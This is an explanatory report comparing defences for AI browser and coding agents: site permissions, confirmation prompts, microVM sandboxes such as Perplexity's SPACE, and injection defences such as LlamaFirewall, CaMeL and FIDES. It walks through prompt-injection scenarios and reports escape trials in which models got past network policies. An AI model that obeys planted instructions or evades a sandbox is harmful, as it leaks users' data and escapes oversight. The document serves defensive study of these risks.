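The designs differ most in whether the agent starts with the user's logins. Brave creates a new profile for the agent, without the cookies or logins from the user's normal profile, and calls this complete isolation the safest approach for now. The user must also start the agent by hand. CyberMaterial's *Brave browser tests agentic AI mode* adds that the agent can't open the browser's settings, its extension store, unencrypted sites or sites Brave has flagged as unsafe.

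OpenAI's cloud browser also starts without the user's logins, but the user can add them. The user types a password into a secure form, which sends it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Before the form appears, another model checks the request for signs of phishing. OpenAI notes that the login persists for later tasks until it expires. The browser can therefore accumulate logged-in accounts, which a hijacked agent could use without their passwords. Users can prevent this buildup by clearing the browser's data.

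For tasks that need the user's existing logins, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a tool that works in the user's signed-in Chrome profile and asks before using each new site. It also asks each time it needs the browsing history, with no option to grant permanent access. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the desktop app's browser has its own separate logins. OpenAI's users can therefore choose how much to expose for each task, provided they understand how three similar products differ.

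Claude in Chrome and Comet use the user's existing logins. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* notes that Comet can act in sessions for email, banking and business applications. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile without sensitive accounts. Users have to set up this profile themselves, whereas Brave provides one automatically.

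OpenAI's Lockdown Mode avoids hijacking by switching the agent off. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes its restrictions as deterministic and reports that OpenAI began offering the mode to personal accounts in June 2026. Business administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, and each exception may give an attacker a way to send data out.

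### Choosing the permitted sites

Google uses a model to decide which sites a task needs, while other companies more often ask the user. OpenAI's cloud browser asks about each new site by default, though the user can let ChatGPT decide or allow every site. In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, the user approves a plan that names the sites Claude may use, and Claude must ask before going beyond it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

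Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes a preview in which the agent could open only a curated set of sites by default, though users could approve others. A stricter setting required approval for every site. The safeguards Microsoft now lists for Browse with Copilot are a consent dialog, site-access settings, and blocklists for high-risk sites such as gambling. The list does not mention the curated set. A blocklist is weaker than a curated set against a new malicious site, because someone has to identify the site before the browser can block it. According to Microsoft's *Coming soon to Edge for Business*, a company's IT department chooses which sites the agent can use.

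None of these lists would stop the planted review, because any of them could reasonably include a well-known grocer. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that reputable sites can also redirect visitors elsewhere. If the software checks only the first address, an attacker may be able to send the agent through a trusted site to an untrusted one.

OpenAI's defense resembles Chrome's check on web addresses. The software checks whether the exact address is in an index of public pages, which a crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. If it is, the agent can load the address. Otherwise, the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI claims protection only against quiet leaks through the address itself, and notes that the page behind a safe address may still contain harmful instructions. The check also wouldn't stop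 the agent from typing private data into a form.

### What the checking model can see

Google, Anthropic and Brave each use a model to compare proposed actions with the user's request, but they give it different information. Google's critic receives only metadata. Brave's checker receives the system prompt, the user's prompt and the response from the model doing the task. According to Anthropic, its automated check can also receive the latest screenshot.

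A screenshot makes some mistakes easier to catch, such as clicking a button with a harmless label that completes an order. But the screenshot may also show the attacker's text, so the same injection could influence both the agent and the model that checks it. Google's critic is harder to attack but has less information about what an action will do. Brave's checker falls between the two, since a hijacked model could repeat the attacker's wording in its response. None of the three companies has published a test comparing these choices. Anthropic's latest results with safeguards on cover the action check and other layers together.

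The companies also respond differently to suspicious content. Chrome's detector blocks actions based on a flagged page. Anthropic uses probes to scan what the agent reads, and says that when a probe detects a likely injection, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion. A mistaken warning disrupts the task less than a mistaken block, but the agent's safety then depends on the model following the warning. OpenAI doubts that filters can catch the most developed attacks, because these attacks increasingly resemble ordinary work emails and are as hard to spot as a lie.

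Anthropic also lists actions that Claude may not take even with the user's permission, such as buying things, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Code could enforce some of these bans. But the list also includes "Completing instructions from emails or web content", and no simple rule can detect whether an action came from such instructions, so that ban must depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic does not specify which of the other bans also do.

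### What confirmation prompts cost

Five of the six designs ask the user to approve some consequential actions, and Microsoft recommends watching its agent closely. The number of interruptions varies. In the grocery task, Chrome might ask only twice, for the sign-in and the payment. With its default settings, OpenAI's cloud browser would also ask about both sites. Claude in manual mode would ask the user to approve one plan and perhaps the entry of personal details, then leave the payment to the user.

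Some of these prompts are more useful than others. When the agent asks whether it may use the grocer's site, the user sees no sign of the planted review and is right to approve. At the payment page, however, the user can see the gift cards in the basket. Safe Url, OpenAI's protection against leaks through links, also produces an informative prompt. When it detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the exact information and asks whether to send it.

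Anthropic's study of its coding agent suggested that unnecessary approval prompts make the useful ones less effective. People may be better at checking a browser agent's actions, since a shopping basket is easier to check than a terminal command, but the companies have published no comparable study of browser agents. OpenAI doesn't rely on strict site lists, partly because frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings.

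Li and colleagues suggest asking the user for approval only when the estimated risk of an action exceeds a limit the user has set, or learning from the user's past approvals. Both would reduce interruptions, but an attacker could try to make a dangerous action look routine. They also suggest periodic summaries of what the agent has done, which interrupt less but arrive too late to prevent a payment or an email.

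Anthropic has already moved away from frequent permission prompts. In its 2025 pilot announcement, *Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic called permissions "the first line of defense". In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the side panel now approves actions automatically by default. A classifier reviews each action, and if it keeps blocking actions, Claude returns to asking the user at every step. Anthropic still suggests considering manual approval for work that involves money, messages or important files.

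Users can also turn most of the prompts off. Claude's "Skip all approvals" mode removes the automatic check as well, and Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task. OpenAI labels the equivalent setting in its Chrome extension "Elevated Risk". According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company's standard warranties do not cover features with that label.

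## How do published designs contain agents that run code?

Designers tend to let an agent that runs code run any program inside a sandbox, and concentrate on controlling what can enter or leave it. The agent can write a new program for every task, so nobody can list in advance everything those programs might do. A browser agent is easier to restrict directly because it acts through pages and buttons, so its designers can list the sites it may use and check each click.

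Perplexity has published more about its sandbox than about its browser. The sandbox, SPACE (Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution), runs the tasks of Perplexity Computer, an agent that does office work over hours or days. According to SiliconANGLE, Computer divides a request into steps and assigns them to more than 19 models, including Claude, Gemini and Grok. Perplexity announced SPACE in July 2026, and in October it released the source code and the results of a trial in which AI models tried to break out of the sandbox.

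### Containers and microVMs

Every operating system has a kernel, the central program that controls memory, files and network connections. Other programs can use these only through the kernel. A container is a group of programs that the kernel limits to a restricted view of the computer, with separate files and a separate network. Containers start quickly and need little memory because they all use the host machine's kernel. For the same reason, a flaw in that kernel may let a program in one container take over the host and every other container on it.

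A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and starts its own kernel, called the guest kernel. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, they also need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, in the virtual devices through which it exchanges data with the host, or in the processor that both share. But ordinary virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory.

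A microVM keeps the separate kernel but leaves out most of the imitation devices, so it is faster and has less code for an attacker to target. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Firecracker, the open-source microVM software that SPACE uses, for its own cloud services. Firecracker relies on KVM, a part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, so the guest still depends on a small part of the host's kernel.

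Either kind of isolation can fail. In tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, advanced models frequently broke out of misconfigured sandboxes when told to try, though none solved the hardest scenarios. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) argues that virtual machines (VMs) are no longer enough either, because a useful VM has to share some software and communication channels with its host.

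AWS also uses microVMs for agents. Brooker (2025), an AWS engineer, described a service that gives each agent session its own microVM for up to eight hours and then destroys it. Anything one session passes to the next has to go through a designated channel, such as a memory service, so developers can see what a hijacked session could have left behind.

### The control plane and the host

*Perplexity Unveils SPACE, a Secure Sandbox Platform for AI Agents* describes SPACE's three layers, based on Perplexity's own account. The top layer, the control plane, manages the sandboxes but doesn't run the agent's code. It receives every request through a single interface, decides whether a task needs a new sandbox, chooses a machine for it, and has the sandbox destroyed when the task ends.

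The second layer consists of services on the host machine, outside the sandbox. They hold the credentials and control network traffic. The design treats any code the agent runs as hostile, so these services have to work even if the agent is trying to defeat them.

The third layer is the Firecracker microVM, which has its own kernel and writable disk. The agent has root access inside it, so it can install packages and change any setting. A coding agent without this access is repeatedly denied permission, and each denial either stops its work or triggers another approval prompt.

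Only one program in the microVM, the SPACE Daemon, communicates with the control plane. It handles commands such as start, pause and take a snapshot. This gives Perplexity's engineers less to secure than if every program in the sandbox could contact the control plane. But a hijacked agent could presumably use root access to tamper with the daemon, so the control plane can't safely trust what the daemon sends.

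### Credentials outside the sandbox

Many sandboxes protect the host well but leave the user's passwords and keys inside the sandbox with the agent. According to SiliconANGLE, Perplexity found this problem when it evaluated existing products before building its own.

In SPACE, the credentials stay on the host. For example, when the agent's code needs a file from the user's online storage, it sends a request without a token. A proxy, a program on the host that relays network traffic, checks that the sandbox may contact the storage service, adds the token and forwards the request. The agent receives the file without ever holding the token. SPACE can also handle a Google sign-in this way.

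This arrangement prevents a particular kind of theft. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy the key and use it later from another computer, and the key won't turn up in a log or in code that the agent publishes. The tokens are also scoped, so each one permits only certain actions. Le Fil IA's *Perplexity publie en open source SPACE, un bac à sable* (2026) adds that SPACE limits how often the agent can make requests and keeps an audit log. (Le Fil IA is a French news site whose articles AI agents write and publish without human review.)

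The attacker can still use the key through the proxy until the session ends. The proxy cannot detect whether the user's request or a planted comment led the agent to seek the file.

### Network limits

Each sandbox has its own gateway on the host, which applies a network policy to every outgoing connection. An operator can cut a sandbox off completely or allow it to reach only certain destinations. The policy is deterministic, and the agent can't switch it off by changing settings inside the microVM, because the gateway runs on the host.

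Reports at the launch stated that a compromised agent couldn't reach anything beyond its permitted scope. Perplexity's own trial later found exceptions.

The operator also decides how strict a policy is. An agent that runs a calculation on an uploaded file may need no network access, but one that does research needs access to much of the web. Perplexity Computer does both, so a single strict policy for all its tasks would make it much less useful.

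### Snapshots and deletion

Destroying a sandbox after each task removes whatever an attacker installed in it. But tasks that last for days have to survive restarts, so SPACE also saves snapshots of the sandbox's memory and files. SiliconANGLE reports that SPACE can update them as often as every minute and keep them for up to a week. A user can resume a task from a snapshot or branch it into several sandboxes.

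Le Fil IA lists four states for a sandbox: running, paused, suspended and deleted. A paused sandbox stays in the host machine's memory with no lasting copy, while a suspended one is on disk and can resume later. SPACE suspends a sandbox after six hours without activity unless the operator changes the setting.

Snapshots weaken the protection that deletion provides. If an attacker's program was in the sandbox when SPACE took the snapshot, restoring the snapshot brings the program back. AWS's design avoids this by discarding everything at the end of a session, though the agent then loses any work it hasn't saved elsewhere. SPACE's snapshots should at least contain none of the user's stored passwords or keys, since those never enter the microVM.

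They contain the user's data, which customers can encrypt with their own keys. If a customer revokes a key, new sandboxes can't read the data, but a sandbox that is already running may have decrypted it beforehand. SiliconANGLE's description of the result as "completely secure" is therefore too strong.

### Creation times

Perplexity reported that SPACE created sandboxes faster than Perplexity's previous provider on the same production traffic. The median creation time fell from 185 to 60 milliseconds, and the time within which 90% of sandboxes were ready fell from 447 to 89 milliseconds.

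Much of the speed comes from preparing sandboxes in advance. SPACE keeps a pool of them with common software already on disk and assigns a matching one when a request arrives. It also uses the Btrfs file system, which lets many sandboxes share one copy of the same files. When an agent changes a file, Btrfs stores the changed part separately for that sandbox.

These speeds also matter for security. If creating a sandbox takes several seconds, developers have a reason to reuse one for several tasks or users, and data from one task may then leak into the next. At 60 milliseconds, they have little reason to reuse one. SPACE created 1.25 million sandboxes in the week before its launch.

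### The open-source release

Perplexity released SPACE as open source on 15 October 2026. Albergotti's *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (2026) described it as software the company had been using against rogue AI agents, a wider purpose than stopping planted instructions. Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* (2026) connects the release to recent cases in which autonomous models broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A sandbox limits what an agent can do whether it has gone rogue or is following planted instructions, because the sandbox's rules don't depend on why the agent misbehaves.

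SPACE is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, and its first public version is 0.8.0. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, change and sell it. The platform includes the interface for managing sandboxes and the host services for virtual machines, networks, storage and credentials. It runs on Linux computers with Intel-type processors and KVM, but not on macOS. The cloud providers CoreWeave, Akamai and Crusoe have agreed to offer SPACE to their customers, according to 东方财富网's *Perplexity将开源AI安全软件* (2026).

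Outside researchers can now examine SPACE in ways they can't examine Comet. They can install it, put any model inside it and attack it without asking Perplexity, and they can read the code that keeps credentials out of the microVM.

The SPACE release covers the sandbox but not the agent that works in it, so it leaves out Perplexity Computer's instructions to its models and its rules for when to ask the user. Researchers also can't tell from the code how Perplexity has configured its own servers. For example, they can confirm that SPACE can block all traffic except to a few sites, but not which sites a customer's task can reach. Le Fil IA reports that Perplexity says all Computer sessions now run on SPACE, but outsiders can't verify this.

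### The escape trial

Perplexity published its trial as *Escaping SPACE: Part I*. According to Le Fil IA, nine models had root access inside the microVM and made 216 runs across two tasks and four configurations. The tasks were to reach a protected secret on the host and to get around the network policy.

| Task | Network access | Runs | Successes before fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the secret on the host | All configurations | 108 | 0 |
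| Get around the network policy | None | 54 | 0 |
| Get around the network policy | Partial | 54 | 11 |

Goodtech instead reports 118 attempts at the first task, with no escapes. The figure of 108 fits the design better, since nine models, four configurations and three runs of each combination make 108 attempts for each task. The extra ten may come from additional runs or an error. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, because zero successes in either 108 or 118 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

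The network results contradict Goodtech's headline, which calls the sandbox "inviolable". With partial network access, agents got past the policy in about one run in five. Four of the nine models did so: Claude Opus 5.0, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Cyber and Kimi K3. For a user mainly worried about stolen data, this failure matters more than the absence of host escapes, because an agent that already has the data can send it out without reaching the host.

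Perplexity then tightened the gateway's checks on where traffic comes from and where it is going. The gateway now decrypts outgoing traffic and checks the site named in it against a list of permitted sites. In a retest, Perplexity verified no further bypasses. However, decrypting traffic means the gateway handles users' data in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target.

The trial has several strengths. The models had root access, a better starting position than most attackers would have, and Perplexity published a result that reflects badly on its own product. The team also tested ten sandboxes from other companies, found at least one way around the network policy in eight of them, and informed each company. This suggests that network limits are a common weak point, though Perplexity has an interest in showing weaknesses in its competitors' products.

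Le Fil IA gives no time limit for the runs, which makes the zero result harder to judge, because a model that stops after an hour may miss a flaw that it would find in a week. The trial also did not pair the models with human experts, as a serious attacker might. Finding new flaws in a microVM is slow, specialised work, so a short trial mostly tests for known flaws and configuration mistakes. That is still worth doing, because AISI's results show that models are good at exploiting such mistakes.

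### Claude Code, Codex and OpenShell

Claude Code and Codex often run on a developer's laptop, next to personal files and credentials for the company's systems. Their local sandboxes use restrictions built into the operating system. The sandboxes start almost instantly and let the agent work directly on the developer's files, but the agent's commands share the laptop's kernel, as they would in a container.

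Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation from late 2025 gives the defaults in the first two columns below. Either company may have changed them since.

| | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the user's computer | Shared with the user's computer | Separate for each task |
| Files the agent's commands can change | The project folder | The project folder and temporary files | Anything inside the microVM |
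| Files they can read | Most of the computer | Most of the computer | Those inside the microVM |
| Network | Approved sites only | None | Set by the operator |
| Credentials | Readable if they are in ordinary files | Readable if they are in ordinary files | Kept on the host |
| Source code | Sandbox open, harness closed | Open | Open |

The most important practical difference may be that Codex's sandbox was on by default, while Claude Code users had to turn theirs on. Codex also had stricter limits on network access. Without a connection, a hijacked command can read a key but can't send it anywhere. But developers often need to download packages, and once they allow a site for downloads, the agent may be able to send data there too.

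Both products let the agent ask to go beyond the sandbox, for instance to run a command that fails inside it. The strength of the sandbox therefore depends partly on who decides these requests. In late 2025 the user normally decided, but Claude Code now leaves most requests to Anthropic's classifier. The agent in SPACE has less need to ask, because it already has full control of its own machine, which holds none of the user's other files.

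Anthropic and OpenAI also run versions of their coding agents on their own servers, and these hosted versions handle credentials more like SPACE does. Claude Code's hosted version uses a proxy that holds the user's code-repository credentials outside the sandbox. Codex's hosted version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

OpenShell, an open-source runtime from NVIDIA, is not tied to one company's agent. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) ran it with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and a Gemma model. OpenShell filters network traffic, so it can catch outgoing data, but it can't stop an attack on the kernel. Red Hat's own product, which puts containers inside microVMs, can stop a kernel attack but can't catch outgoing data. Red Hat recommends using both, and although it has a commercial interest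 in doing so, the reasoning holds. SPACE also combines a microVM with a network gateway, and in Perplexity's trial only the gateway failed.

"Runs in a sandbox" could describe a microVM with unrestricted internet access or a container with none. These protect against different things, so buyers should ask separately about kernel isolation and network access.

### Misuse of legitimate access

A sandbox restricts what an agent can reach, but an agent must reach some valuable things to be useful. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks* finds that Computer, in its default configuration, meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft and can send data out by email, messaging and the browser. Computer meets these conditions because of the work it is designed to do.

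Suppose a user asks such an agent to read this week's customer emails and reply to each customer. One email contains planted instructions to include the company's price list for its other clients. The agent requests the messages from the mail service, and the proxy adds the token to the request. If the model follows the planted instructions, it finds the price list in the company's files, writes a reply that includes it and asks the mail service to send the reply, and the proxy adds the token to that request too.

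In this example, no code escaped the microVM, the credentials stayed on the host, and the gateway allowed only connections to permitted services, but the attacker still got the price list. Even a rule limiting whom the agent may write to would have allowed the message, because replying to that customer was part of the task.

A token that covered only the mailbox would have kept the agent from opening the price list. A person who read the reply before it went out might have noticed the prices, though probably not after approving fifty harmless replies. The audit log would show the theft afterwards, and a limit on requests would help only if the attacker wanted much more data.

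Snapshots can restore files inside the sandbox, but they can't recall an email or bring back a record the agent deleted from another company's service.

Coding agents have a similar problem with the code they write. Every sandbox in the table lets the agent change the project it is working on, because that is the agent's job. A hijacked agent could add a harmful line to the project's code without breaking the sandbox's rules. The line would do no harm inside the sandbox, but the developer may later run the program on an unprotected computer or ship it to customers, so someone still has to review the code before it leaves.

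## What do the released filters and data-flow systems guarantee?

The theft of the price list used only permitted services, so a defence against thefts like it has to check what the agent read, what the user asked for, or where the contents of the message came from. Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published defences that do this in two different ways.

Meta released a set of filters, most of which use models to look for planted instructions or signs that the agent has abandoned its task. The other two systems use information-flow control, which records where each piece of data came from and has ordinary code check that record before allowing an action. Filters are easy to add to an existing agent but catch only some attacks. Information-flow control can completely prevent certain attacks if its assumptions hold, which a developer has to check, but agents complete fewer tasks with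 it.

### The three parts of LlamaFirewall

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, present Meta's open-source filters as a "final layer of defense" for agents. LlamaFirewall has three main parts.

PromptGuard 2 is a detector that scans text before the agent reads it. It has only 86 million parameters, so it can check a passage in about a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split a long web page into pieces. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta found that category too broad to be useful.

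AlignmentCheck uses a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, to compare the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the user's request. If the agent drifts from the request, LlamaFirewall stops it. Chrome's critic makes a similar check but receives only metadata about each action. AlignmentCheck, which Chennabasappa and colleagues call experimental, needs the agent's written reasoning, so it has less to check when a model writes little of its reasoning down.

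CodeShield uses fixed rules to search agent-written code for insecure patterns. If it finds one, the agent has to fix the code and submit it again. These rules would catch a common mistake such as a database query open to SQL injection, but a malicious line that matches no known pattern would get through.

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel agent that reads a review page with hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to an attacker. If PromptGuard 2 detects the instructions, LlamaFirewall discards the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent has stopped planning a trip and started summarising conversations. For a subtler attack, in which the planted text presents the theft as a normal step in booking a holiday, the document lists only AlignmentCheck as a defence.

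### LlamaFirewall's test results

On the benchmark AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a developer's guide that takes its figures from a news report, gives attack success rates of 7.5% with PromptGuard 2 alone, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone and 1.75% with everything switched on. CodeShield probably did little to lower the last figure, because AgentDojo's tasks involve email, banking, travel and Slack rather than programming.

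With all the parts on, utility fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, so the agent completed about a tenth fewer tasks. It failed more than half of its tasks even with the parts off.

Meta's model card reports that PromptGuard 2 prevented 81.2% of AgentDojo attacks at a setting that reduced utility by 3%. That would lower the attack success rate from 17.6% to 3.3%, rather than to 7.5%. The difference is probably due to the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also discards more harmless pages, so any figure for PromptGuard 2 needs to be given with its setting.

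The card's best result for PromptGuard 2 comes from a private Meta test of direct jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes the prompt. The filter caught 97.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. This is weak evidence of how well it catches instructions hidden in an email. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports an 83% detection rate and a 2.5% false positive rate for AlignmentCheck, also on private data.

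None of these results guarantees protection against future attacks. The AgentDojo attacks were not adaptive, and Meta warns that attackers may develop new ones specifically to get past the detector.

The LlamaFirewall package has changed little since its release. piwheels' *llamafirewall* (2025), a release history last updated in May 2026, lists version 1.0.3, from 29 May 2025, as the newest. In an interview for Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa had described possible extensions to cover malicious code execution and unsafe tool use. Meta may have changed the source code without issuing a new package, but anyone who installs the standard package gets filters from spring 2025.

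### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind proposed a deterministic solution in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* a few weeks before Chennabasappa and colleagues gave the lack of such solutions as one reason for their filters. Willison (2025) welcomed the proposal in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years in which he had seen "alarmingly little progress".

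CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison published in 2023. In that pattern, the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second, quarantined model that can't call any tools. CaMeL adds a set of policies and an interpreter, a program that runs the first model's plan line by line and checks the policies before each tool call.

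Suppose a user tells the agent, "Email the budget to Dana at the address in her last message." An attacker has sent a message under Dana's name that gives the attacker's own address. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

1. **The trusted model writes a program.** It sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Dana")
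address = quarantined_model("Find Dana's address", message)
budget  = get_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

2. **The interpreter fetches the message and labels it.** *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL, describes the two labels as Sources, which record where a value came from, and Readers, which record who may see it. The message's source is an outside email.
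3. **The quarantined model extracts the address.** The interpreter stores the address as a variable with the email's label still attached. If the email also tells the agent to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the quarantined model has no tools and the trusted model never sees the text.
4. **The interpreter fetches the budget.** Its label lists the people who may read it, for example the user and the finance team.
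5. **A policy decides whether to send.** The policy receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible policy would deny this call, either because the recipient's address came from an untrusted email or because that address isn't among the budget's permitted readers.

LlamaFirewall would probably miss this attack. The email contains an ordinary sentence about an address, with no attempt to override anything, and an agent that sends the budget there appears to be doing what the user asked.

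The attacker has changed only a value inside the program, so without a policy, CaMeL's interpreter would run all four lines and send the budget to the attacker.

The policy also cannot distinguish a false address from a real one. If Dana really had changed her address, CaMeL would still deny the call, and the user would have to confirm the address or add it to a trusted contact list.

### What CaMeL guarantees

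Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity: the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every call. (Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of this paper, also worked on CaMeL.)

Control-flow integrity still leaves an attacker some influence, because a program can contain branches. For example, a program might send the budget to the whole board if a message is marked urgent, and otherwise send it to Dana. An attacker can mark the message urgent to get the budget sent to the whole board, but can't add a branch that pays an invoice.

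The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the content is true. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a manager a summary of Dana's message. The attacker's email may contain false figures, or instructions that make the quarantined model leave out an overspend. The policy still allows the misleading summary to go out, because the user named the manager and the manager is allowed to read the message. A stricter policy could block any text derived from untrusted email, but then the agent couldn't pass on summaries of outside email at all.

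The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The user's request has to be trustworthy, which it may not be if the user pastes in text from a website. The tool descriptions and labels have to be accurate, and the policies have to cover the harm in question. The interpreter also has to track every way one value can affect another.

CaMeL's interpreter does not fully meet the last condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in 2026. A program might set a variable called "urgent" to false and change it to true only if the email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the change never runs, and the variable keeps its trusted label even though the email determined its value. Garby and colleagues also found that when CaMeL retries a failed program, the pattern of failures can reveal information.

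*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the programming language. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

These flaws matter less than they would in a filter, because one fix to an interpreter can stop all attacks of a given kind. But "secure by design" describes the design, and a particular version of the software may not implement it correctly.

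*Ten Months After CaMeL, Where Are the Secure AI Agents?* (Pignati, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests with other models found a larger gap.

### FIDES

Microsoft's system, FIDES, keeps the ordinary agent loop and gives each piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The confidentiality label shows who may read the data, and the integrity label shows whether it is trusted.

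When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both:

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dee} = {Ben, Carl}

Integrity follows the same principle, so a summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is untrusted.

The same rule applies to the model's context. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would prevent it from sending messages or making payments. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model. If a tool returns an email with a reliable date and an untrusted body, the model sees the date and a variable name in place of the body. It can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model summarise it, without reading the body.

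The policies can then be quite precise. For example, one can require that trusted context determine the recipient but let the message body contain untrusted text. That would block the false address for Dana but allow an ordinary summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which such a policy would let through.

FIDES can adapt to what it finds more easily than CaMeL can. Suppose the user asks the agent to check for meeting requests and add any to the calendar. The quarantined model checks for a request and can answer only "yes" or "no". The main model is allowed to read that answer and decide what to do next, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. The attacker could still invent a meeting, but couldn't turn the calendar task into a payment.

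The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that secret data does not flow directly into anything an attacker can observe. It doesn't cover what the attacker can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent visits one public website when a contract is signed and another when it isn't, the owner of either site may learn whether the contract was signed. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would prevent this, but it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

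### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the benchmark's most effective attack against that model. A basic agent allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES allowed none with its policies on and 21 with them off, because nothing then stopped the model from opening the hidden variables.

That zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, which the researchers reviewed and discounted. Across their tests, they discounted cases in which a policy had blocked the action, the policies allowed the action, or the injection changed some text without changing what the agent did. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of whether the policies hold, but a manager who received an altered summary might count the last kind as a successful attack.

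The labelling also helped FIDES somewhat. AgentDojo doesn't specify which data is trustworthy, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company deploying an agent doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear, and an attacker can use any untrusted field the company fails to mark.

The paper reports that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both had to obey the policies. However, FIDES with policies completed 50% of tasks on average across AgentDojo's four environments, compared with 84% for the basic agent without policies. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the hidden variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

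Some of the lost tasks failed by design. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The file is untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or read untrusted data that it didn't need.

One task succeeded even though the policies should have blocked it. The user asked the agent to change the password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts alone and never read the untrusted descriptions, so its context stayed trusted and the policies allowed the password change.

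### CaMeL with several agents

Many products now divide a task among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system.

Researchers built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2 and CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A record in the database contained instructions to also email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator treated the record as untrusted and followed their original plans. But the coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instructions, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the request and wrote a plan that sent the email.

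The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that any system of two or more such agents is exposed to it if even one tool returns untrusted data, because some user request will always lead one agent to read that data and then instruct another based on it. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data as variables, which the receiving agent's planner can use but not read. In the example, the notification agent would receive the instruction "send the provided text to Julie" and a variable containing the summary.

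On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Utility, undefended | Utility, CaMeL on each agent | Utility, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
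| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
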